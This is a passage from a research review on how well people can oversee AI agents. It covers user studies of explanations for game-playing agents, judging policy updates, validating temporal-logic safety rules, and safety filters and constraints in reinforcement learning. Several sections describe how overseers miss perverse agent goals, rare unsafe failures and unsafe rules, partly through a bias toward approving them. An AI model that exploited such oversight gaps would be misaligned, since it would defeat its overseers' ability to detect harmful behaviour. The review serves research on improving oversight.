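- **Lose a life:** minus half a point for every time step that the agent stays alive, so the best strategy is to die quickly.

They then took 20 moments from the game and generated explanations of what each of the four agents would do at each one. Since the same picture appeared with all four goals, people couldn't work out the goal from the picture alone. Each of the 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each kind, choosing the goal from the list and saying how confident they were. After each set of four questions, they rated how well the explanations had helped them understand the agent's goal.

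| Explanation | Correct (chance level 25%) | Answers marked "confident" or "very confident" | Correct when confident | Average rating for understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during its training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
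| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video did better than chance for all four goals. With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four questions right, compared with about 5 expected from guessing. With each of the other explanations, between 5 and 9 people did.

The heat maps misled people. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed the same things would be important to the agent's neural network as to a person with that goal, and chose a different goal when they weren't.

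People were badly overconfident. With heat maps, they were confident or very confident in about half of their answers, but only 24% of those answers were right. With the sentence stating the next action, 21% of the answers people were most sure of were right, although there were only 48 of these. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only with the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

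People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation did not match how accurately they identified the agent's goal. They rated their understanding of the video 3.56 and of the next-action sentence 3.50, even though they identified the goal almost twice as often with the video. Towers and colleagues also found that, for each kind of explanation, people who said they understood it well were no more accurate than people who said they didn't.

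It isn't clear why the video worked best. It was designed to explain what the agent might do in the future, but it also let people watch the agent play, while the next-action sentence and the heat map each covered a single decision. No group watched ordinary footage without an explanation, so the experiment can't rule out that such footage would have worked just as well.

The experiment itself may also have lowered the scores. Some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and there were no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents sometimes pursued their goals badly, which would make those goals harder to recognize. The experiment used one trained agent per goal, so some of the differences between goals may be due to peculiarities of those four agents.

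### Believing that an agent wants to lose

The agent trained to lose a life is the most interesting for safety because its goal is the opposite of what a designer would normally want. Towers and colleagues included it to test whether people recognize irrational behavior as easily as rational behavior.

Towers and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to believe an agent would try to lose a life, but they present this as a hypothesis that needs more research. When people saw only the next action, they chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times and "lose a life" only 86 times, although each was the right answer 100 times. This is quite weak evidence for the hypothesis. People chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" even less often, 59 times, although that goal is not perverse. Random guessing would also produce a count as low as 86 fairly often. People who knew only the next action,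 such as a left turn, may have chosen the most familiar ways to play Ms. Pac-Man.

The answers based on the video are more worrying. Of 100 answers about the agent that was trying to die, 45 were right, 28 said that it wanted pills and ghosts, and 21 said that it was trying to survive. The pills-and-ghosts answer is an understandable mistake, since an agent with either goal has a reason to run toward ghosts. But the 21 survival answers gave the opposite of the agent's real goal, even with the best explanation in the experiment.

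People can recognize a perverse goal when the evidence is obvious. When participants saw the chart of expected rewards, they identified the life-losing agent 50.5% of the time, while their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. The life-losing agent was the only one that expected negative rewards, so participants could identify it by the minus sign alone. Outside the laboratory, an agent with a harmful goal might not have such an obvious sign.

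Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, provide some reason to take the hypothesis seriously. They showed 43 people videos of two agents at the beginning, middle and end of training. One agent was learning to clean up dirt without breaking furniture, and the other to push an object to a target. In 832 statements, observers described the agents in largely human terms, as having goals, knowledge and ways of deciding and learning, including by reasoning, though they sometimes said an agent had no goal. The study didn't test for a bias toward harmless goals, but people who see an agent as humanlike may well expect it to want what a person would want.

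Such an expectation can be rational. Suppose an overseer believes that 1 in 100 agents has a harmful goal, and sees behavior that is four times as likely from a harmful agent as from a harmless one. The odds that the agent is harmful rise from 1:99 to 4:99, so the probability is still only about 4%. The overseer would be right to conclude that the agent is probably harmless, but deploying it without further checks could be a serious mistake if the harm would be large. Studies of goal identification therefore need to report how often people miss a harmful goal, as well as their average accuracy.

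The experiment also made the harmful goal easier to consider by listing it among four goals. A real overseer would have to think of it unprompted. But an overseer could watch whole games, and would soon suspect an agent that repeatedly runs straight into ghosts.

### Judging whether an update helped

People who correct an agent also have to judge whether the correction worked. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with an agent that moves around a grid, picking up balls. Blue and green balls earn points, while red balls, lava and extra steps lose them. In each of five rounds, a person watched the agent on one board and marked the actions they would have changed. The system then offered a new policy from a set trained in advance, choosing the one that agreed best with the person's corrections so far.

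All participants were warned that an update could make the agent worse. Three groups watched the old and new policies side by side before accepting or rejecting each update. One group saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A fourth group saw no demonstration and got every update automatically. The analysis covered 280 people.

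The choice of board made a big difference when an update was harmful, meaning it lowered the agent's average score across 18 boards. People who saw the contrasting board made the right choice 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the same board as before were right only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most harmful updates. For helpful updates, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Solomon and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume that feedback improves an agent, and that a contrasting demonstration counteracts this. The assumption is natural and usually correct, since 65% of updates raised the average score in the group without demonstrations. But a misleading demonstration could also explain the results. The system chose each new policy because it agreed with people's corrections, so the policy could easily do better on the board where they had just made some of those corrections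 and worse elsewhere. People who watched that board may have judged what they saw correctly. When asked, in effect, about that board alone, they did better than the contrast group, accepting 89.8% of the updates that helped there, compared with 77.7%. The experiment can't separate excessive faith in feedback from the effect of a misleading demonstration, though either could mislead an overseer.

The test statistics show that the researchers treated up to five decisions by the same person as independent. If the correlation between one person's decisions were 0.2, correcting for it would increase the standard error by at most about a third, and the main result (reported p = 0.0002) would still be significant.

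The contrasting demonstrations may also have led to better-placed trust. At the end, people chose whether to play the next game themselves or leave it to the agent, with a bonus that depended on the score. In the contrast group, people who left the game to the agent had better agents than those who chose to play. The other groups showed no such difference. This result is more useful than a higher trust rating because it shows people relying on agents that deserved their trust. Overall satisfaction with the demonstrations was similar in every group that saw them, and people preferred the same board for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

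An important practical limitation of the method is that the researchers had to know the correct scoring rule and run both policies on many boards to find the contrasting board. Anyone who can do that can also calculate which policy is better without asking a person. Human judgment matters most when the scoring rule leaves something out, but then a search based on that rule may pick the wrong board. One could instead look for situations where the two policies behave most differently, which doesn't require a scoring rule.

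### Revealing how a car trades safety against efficiency

Some situations reveal almost nothing about an agent's priorities. On an empty highway, a cautious self-driving car and an aggressive one will both stay in their lane at the speed limit. The difference shows when the car has to merge and another vehicle is in the way, because it can either speed up and cut in or slow down and merge behind. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tried to select the examples that teach people the most about such trade-offs.

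The simulated car chose its path using a weighted sum of several measures, such as how close it came to the other car, how much it accelerated and how far it remained from its goal. The weights determined how the car traded safety against efficiency. The researchers modeled a person as starting with many possible sets of weights and ruling some out after each example. A program then picked the examples most likely to leave that person believing in the right set.

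A perfect reasoner needed only one example, because every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers tried other models of the learner, including one that rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

After watching the examples, people predicted which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Higher confidence raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. Examples chosen with the "visibly different" model led to better scores than the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not to significantly better scores than eight random examples (p = 0.23).

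Huang and colleagues then noticed that people who had seen the car respond in only one way to a type of situation, such as by cutting in ahead of another car, tended to think it would always respond that way. They were worse at predicting the opposite response than people who had seen no examples of that type. When the researchers added examples to cover every response, people did significantly better than with random examples (p = 0.049), although this result might not remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The number of examples people saw had almost no correlation with their performance (r = 0.03).

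If a company demonstrates its car's safety with ten clips of the car waiting for other vehicles, viewers may therefore conclude that it always waits. They could then be less prepared for it to cut in than if they had never seen the clips. The experiment tested only one set of weights and one other car on the road, so it doesn't show how strong this effect would be in real traffic.

### Ordinary behavior and rare failures

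The experiments provide reasonable evidence that the right explanation or examples can help people predict what an agent ordinarily does. They provide very little evidence about rare unsafe behavior, because almost none measured it. Even in the experiment with dangerous shapes, the agent always avoided the danger. People who predicted this correctly had learned what the agent avoided, but nobody tested whether they could foresee a case where it would fail to avoid the danger.

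Adding more questions of the same kind would not fix this. Suppose an agent does something unsafe in 1% of situations. A test with eight randomly chosen clips, the number Madumal and colleagues used, has a 92% chance of including no unsafe behavior. A test would need about 300 clips to have a 95% chance of including even one example, and one example is far too few to measure how well people predict such cases.

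Researchers therefore have to choose situations deliberately, but each method of choosing them has a limitation. Huber and colleagues used the agent's own Q-values, which may not reflect a danger the agent never learned about. Solomon and colleagues used the correct scoring rule, which real overseers often lack. Huang and colleagues covered every response on a list, which works only if somebody thought to list the dangerous response.

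A more direct test would be to give agents rare faults on purpose and see whether people find them. The test with the life-losing agent came close to this, but that agent's fault affected everything it did. A harder and more realistic test would use faulty agents that play normally in 99 games out of 100. It would also include agents without faults, because otherwise people could get every answer right by calling every agent faulty.

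## Judging whether an agent's formal rules are safe

A person who watches clips of an agent may never see its rare failures. A written rule could help because it applies to every situation, including ones nobody has filmed. An overseer could read the rule that limits a robot's movements and work out whether it permits anything dangerous, instead of watching the robot cross a room 300 times. This only works if people can tell what a rule permits, and in experiments they have found that difficult even when the rule was short.

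### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. One version, signal temporal logic (STL), can include numbers such as distances and time limits. Its operator G ("globally") means that something is true at every step in a period, and F ("finally") means that it is true at some step in the period. A robot in a game of capture the flag might have this rule:

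G[0,30](distance to opponent ≥ 2) ∧ F[0,30](distance to flag = 0)

In English, this means "from step 0 to step 30, always stay at least two squares from the opponent, and at some point in those 30 steps, reach the flag". The robot may take any path that meets both conditions.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) observe in *STL* that researchers who call such rules interpretable seem to mean that the numbers in them have a clear meaning and, sometimes, that the rules are fairly short. A neural network, by contrast, contains a huge number of values that mean nothing to a reader. Software can also prove that a system obeys such a rule, which is very useful for safety.

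However, the rule itself may be wrong. Suppose someone types G[0,20] instead of G[0,30]. The robot could then keep its distance for 20 steps and walk up to the opponent on step 25, on its way to the flag. Software could prove that the robot always obeys its rule, and the robot would still lose. Engineers use *verification* to mean checking a system against its rules, and *validation* to mean checking that the system does what people want. Validation usually needs a person, who in this case has to notice that the rule ends at step 20 instead of step 30.

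### The capture-the-flag experiment

Siu and colleagues tested how well people can do this. In their game, the blue team has to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. The red agents, if there were any, never moved. Each of the 62 participants saw a series of maps, each with a rule for the blue team, and chose one of three answers:

- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
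- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it. (For example, it requires the team to reach a flag ten squares away in five steps.)
- The rule is invalid, because some plans that obey it lose.

Everyone first learned the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They then judged 30 cases chosen at random from a set of 60. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

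On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, but because half of the 60 rules were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. With the correction for base rates described earlier, the average participant's score is (0.45 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = −0.1. Most people would have done at least as well by approving every rule without reading it, though the large standard deviation means some did much better.

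The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English text. This suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main problem. The complexity of the rules had no significant effect either, although participants tended to make slightly more mistakes on complex ones. The rules contained only 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment provides little evidence about much longer rules.

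Participants who rated themselves more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such rules, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (ρ = 0.28). Education also predicted accuracy in a regression (p = 0.014), but Siu and colleagues do not describe adjusting for each person giving 30 answers. The correlation between education and each person's total score was not significant (p = 0.079).

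People were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.005) but only 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 people most familiar with formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. Reviewers' confidence would therefore be a poor guide to which of their decisions to check again.

### A bias toward approving

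People judged valid rules correctly significantly more often than not (d = 0.82), but they were usually wrong about invalid rules, which allowed a loss (d = −1.12). Here d is the difference between the numbers of right and wrong answers in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Since people got more than half of the valid rules right but only 45% of all rules, they must have got fewer than about 40% of the invalid ones right.

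Someone who approves every rule gets all the valid ones right, so participants' performance on valid rules is not good evidence of skill. The scoring made participants look worse on invalid rules, because anyone who realized that a rule was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit. But the scoring can't explain why they did so well on valid rules, where random guessing would have been right only a third of the time.

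Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A rule is valid only if every plan wins, so people have to look for a losing plan, and finding one is enough to show that the rule is invalid. Siu and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study of people who knew a related logic. These people had the easier task of judging whether a single sequence of events satisfied a rule, and they did better overall. They were right significantly more often than wrong, and the only exceptions were in one group's judgments of sequences that broke the rule.

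A bias toward approving is particularly costly in oversight. For example, suppose two reviewers each check 100 rules, of which 90 are safe and 10 would let a robot hit someone:

| | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe rules approved | 86 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Unsafe rules approved | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 89% | 81% |

The lenient reviewer is more accurate but approves seven dangerous rules instead of one. The strict reviewer makes 14 more needless rejections and 6 fewer dangerous approvals, so the strict reviewer is better if a dangerous approval is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless rejection (14 / 6). It is usually far worse than that, because an engineer takes another look at a rejected rule, whereas the robot starts work once a rule is approved, and nobody may look at the rule again until there is an accident.

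The experiment gave participants no special reason to be careful about approving rules, because every correct answer earned the same amount. They also didn't know how many of the rules were valid. Siu and colleagues note that real reviewers would probably have some idea of this and could face serious consequences for a mistake, either of which might change how readily they approve.

### Claims that rules are interpretable

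Siu and colleagues also checked whether researchers who call temporal logic interpretable had tested that claim on people. They searched Web of Science, a database of research papers, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with a word such as "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that formal rules are interpretable to people. Three of the 25 cited social-science research, but none used it to design their method, and none tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the rules. A broader search might have found exceptions, but human tests are rare throughout research on explainable AI.

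Similar claims still appear. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) describe a program that summarizes a trained robot's observed behavior as a rule "in a human-interpretable form". They score the rules on having few conditions, few "or"s and similar results across repeated runs, and leave user studies to future work. These criteria are reasonable guesses about what helps readers, but Siu and colleagues found no significant benefit from simpler rules, at least among the short ones they tested.

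A rule that only summarizes an agent's behavior can also fail to capture that behavior fully. One of the robots that Yuasa and colleagues studied had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. The program's usual rule for this robot left out the expected condition about not touching the obstacle, so even a person who understood the rule perfectly would learn nothing from it about the obstacle. The condition was probably missing because contact with the obstacle was too rare in the data.

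### Practice and feedback

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, tested whether people judge rules better if they work through examples themselves. A 2014 analysis of 225 studies found that this standard teaching method improves students' performance in science and engineering courses.

In the experiment, 55 participants each judged ten rules. A robot won by reaching a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of any opponent, and the opponents again stood still. One group only judged the rules. The other two groups had to draw paths for the robot before they could answer. They needed three winning paths to call a rule valid and one losing path to call it invalid. All of these paths were supposed to obey the rule, but only one of these groups had software that checked this.

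| Group | Accuracy (chance level 50%) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.453). Practice could still have helped a little. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up and four who had thought aloud during the task, which left only about 15 people in each group. With groups that small, the study had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if practice raised accuracy by at least about 16 percentage points. The training also lasted only one session, whereas much of the research supporting this way of teaching covers a semester or more.

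The results are higher than the 45% in the first experiment, but they aren't directly comparable because the second experiment had two possible answers instead of three, so guessing was right half of the time. It also left out people who gave up. On the other hand, its rules were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols. The fairest comparison is with the group that had no practice, which achieved 24% of the possible improvement over random guessing, compared with 18% in the first experiment. Because the rules and the people were different, this is not good evidence that anyone had become better at the task.

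The bias toward approving, which was strong in the first experiment, did not clearly appear again. Whether a rule was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because of the new format, or because there were only about 430 answers to analyze instead of 1,860. The bias may depend on how researchers ask the question.

The paths people drew help explain their mistakes. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. But people also made mistakes when they understood the rule. When a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that obeyed it (p < 0.001). Someone could follow the rule perfectly, draw three winning paths and approve it without noticing that it also allowed a losing path. Some of the right answers were probably lucky, since a losing path that breaks the rule doesn't show that the rule is invalid.

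One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and then looking for a way the rule would let it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might judge rules better than experts in formal methods, but they did not test this.

### What the experiments leave open

Real overseers could perform worse than these participants did. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules in the first experiment were at most a paragraph long, much shorter than those in any real system. Real overseers would also have to account for opponents and pedestrians that move.

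Real overseers could do better than the participants, who had little training. Even experts in formal methods rarely check rules by hand in this way. An engineer who has worked with a robot for years knows where it tends to go wrong. Siu and colleagues don't claim to have measured how well people would perform in practice, and they don't think researchers should abandon formal rules as explanations.

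Another objection is that the study didn't need people, because software could have checked the rules against a goal as precise as "reach the flag without getting caught". Hurley and colleagues used a precise goal so that every question would have a definite answer, but it stood in for goals that are harder to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They argue that if people struggle to check rules against a simple goal, they will probably struggle more with a complicated one. This is plausible but not certain, since most people know more about cyclists than about capture the flag on a grid.

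Judging everything a rule permits is also an unusually hard test, and people do much better when they only have to say what a rule means. In *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), 38 people with no training in logic learned to use menus that turn queries such as "the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4" into temporal-logic formulas. They then matched queries to videos and English descriptions. Accuracy was about 90% on four of the six questions, where guessing would have scored 25%. Most mistakes came from mixing up "behind" and "in front of" or from misunderstanding conditions that applied to the whole clip.

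### Showing people examples

If people understand a rule but miss some of its consequences, software could show them those consequences. Siu and colleagues recommend presenting rules together with examples of the behavior they allow. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing edge cases automatically. Software can calculate how narrowly a path satisfies an STL rule, so it could search for paths that barely satisfy it. For the faulty rule with G[0,20], this search might find a path that approaches the opponent on step 21, which would make the mistake easy to see.

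Amitai and colleagues tested a related idea, letting people use menus to find clips of an agent. They gave a simulated car a deliberate fault. It drove normally until it was in the second lane and directly above another car on the screen, and then it tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students watched two videos of the fault and tried to work out what triggered it. Eight could then search for clips, while the other five got a fixed set of clips of important moments. Four of the eight found the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The students also knew that the car was faulty and had seen the fault, whereas an overseer might not know to look for one.

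*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of examples. The tool starts with several formal rules that might match what a person wants, some of which a language model may have written. It finds concrete cases that the rules treat differently, and the person accepts or rejects each one. The tool drops a rule once two of the person's answers contradict it.

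In one experiment, 150 people tried to find the access policy that matched a written description. These policies control who may do what, such as which staff may edit a financial document. A third of the participants chose from a list of four policies without seeing examples, and the rest judged examples, with or without the list.

| Policy | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
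| Accounting | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Examples improved accuracy for every policy. The improvement was significant for both groups that saw examples on the accounting policy, and for the group that saw examples and a list on the grading policy. Adding the list to the examples made no significant difference.

Prasad and colleagues also tested temporal logic, using descriptions such as "the red light is on in exactly one state". Fifty people recruited online, whom the researchers did not expect to know the notation, found the right formula 56% of the time by judging examples. In two earlier studies, people trained in temporal logic were right 43% and 44% of the time. But the trained people had to write the formula themselves, while the novices' tool started with three to nine candidates, always including the correct one. The novices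 were clearly better on only one of the three problems.

The most relevant result for approval bias comes from a problem with no correct answer. People had to choose which of four patterns matched valid dates, but all four were wrong. Of the 50 people who saw only the list, 32 chose one of the wrong patterns and 13 realized that none was right. With examples, 66% to 70% of people rejected all four. In the experiment with access policies, examples also made people more likely to reject every candidate when one was correct. So the tool may partly replace wrong approvals with needless rejections, which is often preferable in oversight.

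These participants knew what the rule was supposed to do and checked whether particular cases matched. None of them had to judge whether a rule was safe. The tool also looks mainly for cases where the candidate rules give different results, so it can miss a mistake they all share. If a language model writes four rules for the robot and all of them stop protecting it after step 20, they may give the same result for every path that reaches the opponent on step 25, and the person may never see such a path.

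## Why separating safety from the task might make behavior easier to predict

The capture-the-flag rules covered safety and the task together, so people had to think about both at once. Some designers instead make safety a separate part of the agent, with a simple rule such as "never take an action with a collision risk of 20% or more". Anyone who knows that rule can rule out some of a robot's actions without knowing how they would help with its task. This reasoning works in a simple example but can fail for real agents.

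### Limits and weights

The constrained Markov decision process mentioned earlier keeps the task and the safety requirement separate. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, write it like this, where π is the policy:

maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here R(π) is the expected total reward, C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the limit. If every bump costs 1 and d is 0.2, the robot may bump the table once in five crossings on average. A common way to solve the problem is to combine the two parts in a single formula, the Lagrangian:

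R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the agent in effect trains on reward − λ × cost. Training raises λ while the expected cost is above the limit and lowers it while the expected cost is below. Designers often skip this adjustment and set λ by hand.

An observer can learn more from a limit than from a weight. In *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, whereas a weight "has no meaning on its own". For example, if a designer starts counting rewards in cents instead of dollars, every reward becomes 100 times as large, and the same λ gives safety a hundredth of its former influence. The change of units doesn't affect the meaning of a limit such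 as one bump in five crossings.

Even designers find it hard to predict how an agent will behave from its reward weights. Roy and colleagues trained game characters to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying out of lava 99% of the time, and tried seven weights for each requirement. Only 2 of the 49 combinations produced a character that met both requirements and did the task well. When they added a third requirement, not running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations worked. An observer who knows only the weights would probably be no better at predicting the result.

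Limits have drawbacks too. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for soft preferences and note that a system may meet a limit on its training data but exceed it on new data.

### Where designers can separate safety

"Separate" can describe at least five parts of a system:

- The stated objective. A constrained decision process keeps reward and cost apart on paper, but Lagrangian training usually produces one policy that mixes them.
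- The critics. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a safety critic to estimate the probability of a future failure, such as a walking robot falling over. The agent discards actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and a single policy chooses among the rest. That policy also learns from the safety critic, which is why *xSRL* counts this method as joint safety training.
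- The policies. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a task policy on reward alone and a recovery policy to reduce risk. The task policy acts unless a critic rates its proposed action as too risky, in which case the recovery policy takes over.
- A filter around the agent. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes three components: a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, and a scheme for overriding the agent. The shield that Rieder and colleagues turned into decision trees does a similar job.
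- The labels people give. For language models, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use separate human judgments of helpfulness and harm to train a reward model and a cost model.

An agent can have one kind of separation without the others, so an observer who knows only that safety and the task are "separate" can predict little about how the agent will act.

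### A worked example

Suppose the robot is in a crowded room and has three options. The last two columns show its joint score, task value − λ × risk, for two values of λ.

| Action | Task value | Risk of a bump | Score with λ = 10 | Score with λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past the table | 10 | 0.40 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Go around | 8 | 0.15 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Wait | 3 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 2.92 |

A threshold rule picks the action with the best task value among those with a risk below 0.2. This sends the robot around the table. The joint score with λ = 10 does the same, but with λ = 4 the robot squeezes past.

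Now suppose the door is about to close, which raises the task value of squeezing past to 20. The threshold rule still sends the robot around. With λ = 10, the joint score for squeezing past rises to 16, so the robot takes the risk.

To predict what a robot will do under the threshold rule, an observer has to know which actions have a risk below 0.2 and which of those is best for the task, but not how much the robot would gain from the actions the rule forbids. If the robot uses the joint score instead, the observer also has to know λ and the size of the gains, which may be hard to see from outside.

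This advantage depends on how designers define risk. Rieder and colleagues' shield calculates risks on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, so the task doesn't affect them. The critics in *Learning to be Safe* and *Recovery RL* estimate the risk if the agent keeps following its actual policy, which depends on the task. If the closing door makes the robot hurry later in the crossing, the risk of going around might rise from 0.15 to 0.25. The threshold rule would then forbid going around too, and an observer would need to know about the door.

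### Limits on average risk

A constrained decision process doesn't usually lead to the threshold rule, because it limits the average risk. With the original task values and an average risk limit of 0.2, the robot does best by squeezing past on one crossing in five and going around on the others. Its average risk is then 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20, and its average task value is 8.4, compared with 8 for always going around.

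If squeezing past is worth 20, the best policy is to squeeze past on 47% of crossings and wait on the other 53%. Even someone who knew this policy could predict the next action correctly only 53% of the time.

Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under such a limit may have to be random. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The paper instead recommends policies that always do the same thing in the same circumstances. The best policy of this kind is very hard to compute, but McMahan's algorithm can efficiently find nearly optimal ones for several types of limit.

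No fixed λ solves the problem either. When squeezing past is worth 20, it scores highest for any λ below about 45 and waiting scores highest above that, so going around never scores highest. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) also gives an example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best constrained policy.

A limit on average risk also links decisions that an observer might want to consider one at a time. *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences* (2011) shows that under an overall limit on resources, an agent can't choose the best action in each state independently. If the room has two tables, the robot's choice at the first may depend on how much of its risk allowance it needs to keep for the second. A limit on expected cost also still permits rare catastrophic failures, as Oh, Nguyen and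 colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

### A change in the agent or in its description

With the original task values, the threshold rule and the joint score with λ = 10 both send the robot around the table, so someone watching could not tell which design it used. If people predicted the "separate" robot better, it might be because researchers had told them a simple rule rather than because the robot itself was more predictable.

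A proof by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues makes this objection more general. They consider an ideal filter, which overrides an action only if the action could lead to a state where the agent can't be sure of staying safe. They prove that an agent trained with this filter can eventually earn as much reward as the best policy that never fails. They wanted to show that filters need not reduce performance. But if only one policy is best, the proof also implies that a filtered agent would behave identically to an ideal agent trained directly under the requirement never to fail.

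An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by describing the same agent in different ways and by giving the same kind of description of agents with different designs. Each description would have to be true of its agent. If tests had confirmed it, for instance, researchers could tell people that the jointly trained robot avoids risks of 20% or more. That description would be less dependable, though, because the joint score doesn't guarantee that it will stay true when the stakes rise.

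### Near the threshold

Suppose the estimated risk of squeezing past is 0.21 instead of 0.40. The threshold rule forbids squeezing past, but underestimating the risk by slightly more than 0.01 would allow it, so an observer who can't tell a 21% risk from a 19% risk can't predict what the robot will do. With λ = 10, the joint score is 7.9 for squeezing past and 6.5 for going around. The robot would squeeze past unless the estimate rose above 0.35, so in this case its choice is easier to predict under the joint score.

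With the original numbers, the threshold rule tolerates larger errors. Underestimating the risk of squeezing past by a little more than 0.05 changes which action is chosen under the joint score, while under the threshold rule the error must be more than 0.20. Any rule for choosing between a few actions has a point at which small errors matter, but with a threshold the observer knows where that point is.

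Some agents will spend a lot of time close to behaving dangerously, because that is often how they earn the most reward. In one task Oh, Nguyen and colleagues used, a simulated car earned more reward for circling faster inside a walled area, but going faster also made it more likely to hit the wall.

### What the backup does

When a filter rejects an action, another action has to replace it. The threshold rule in the example picks the best permitted action, but a recovery policy that minimizes risk would make the robot wait for as long as the task policy kept proposing to squeeze past. An observer who knew the threshold but not the recovery policy would wrongly expect the robot to go around.

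Training can remove this difference. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the task policy as if its proposal had caused whatever the recovery policy did. The robot would learn that proposing to squeeze past earns only 3, the value of waiting, while proposing to go around earns 8, so it would propose going around. An observer therefore needs to know how designers trained the task policy, as well as what the backup does, to predict the robot's behavior.

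When every action is too risky, some designs use a fixed action, such as braking or landing, instead of the least risky one. A fixed action is easy to remember, whereas a learned recovery policy is another neural network and may be as hard to predict as the task policy.

A safety filter's fallback policy can affect behavior even when it is not in control. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that a filter with a weak fallback policy has to intervene more often and confine the system to a smaller set of situations. For example, a filter that can only brake the robot slowly has to stop it farther from the table than one that can also make it swerve.

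According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most existing filters either leave an action alone or override it. The switch between the two can surprise people. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two filters in a study of 83 people driving in a racing simulator. The conventional filter did nothing until the last moment it could still keep the car safe, then took full control. The new filter made smaller corrections earlier, letting the safety margin shrink by no more than a set fraction at each step.

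The gradual filter was at least as good at preventing failures, and drivers felt more in control and more comfortable with it. These ratings describe how driving with a filter felt and don't show whether people could predict what it would do. Gradual corrections might be harder to predict, since their size depends on both the driver's action and the current margin.

### When the risk estimate is wrong

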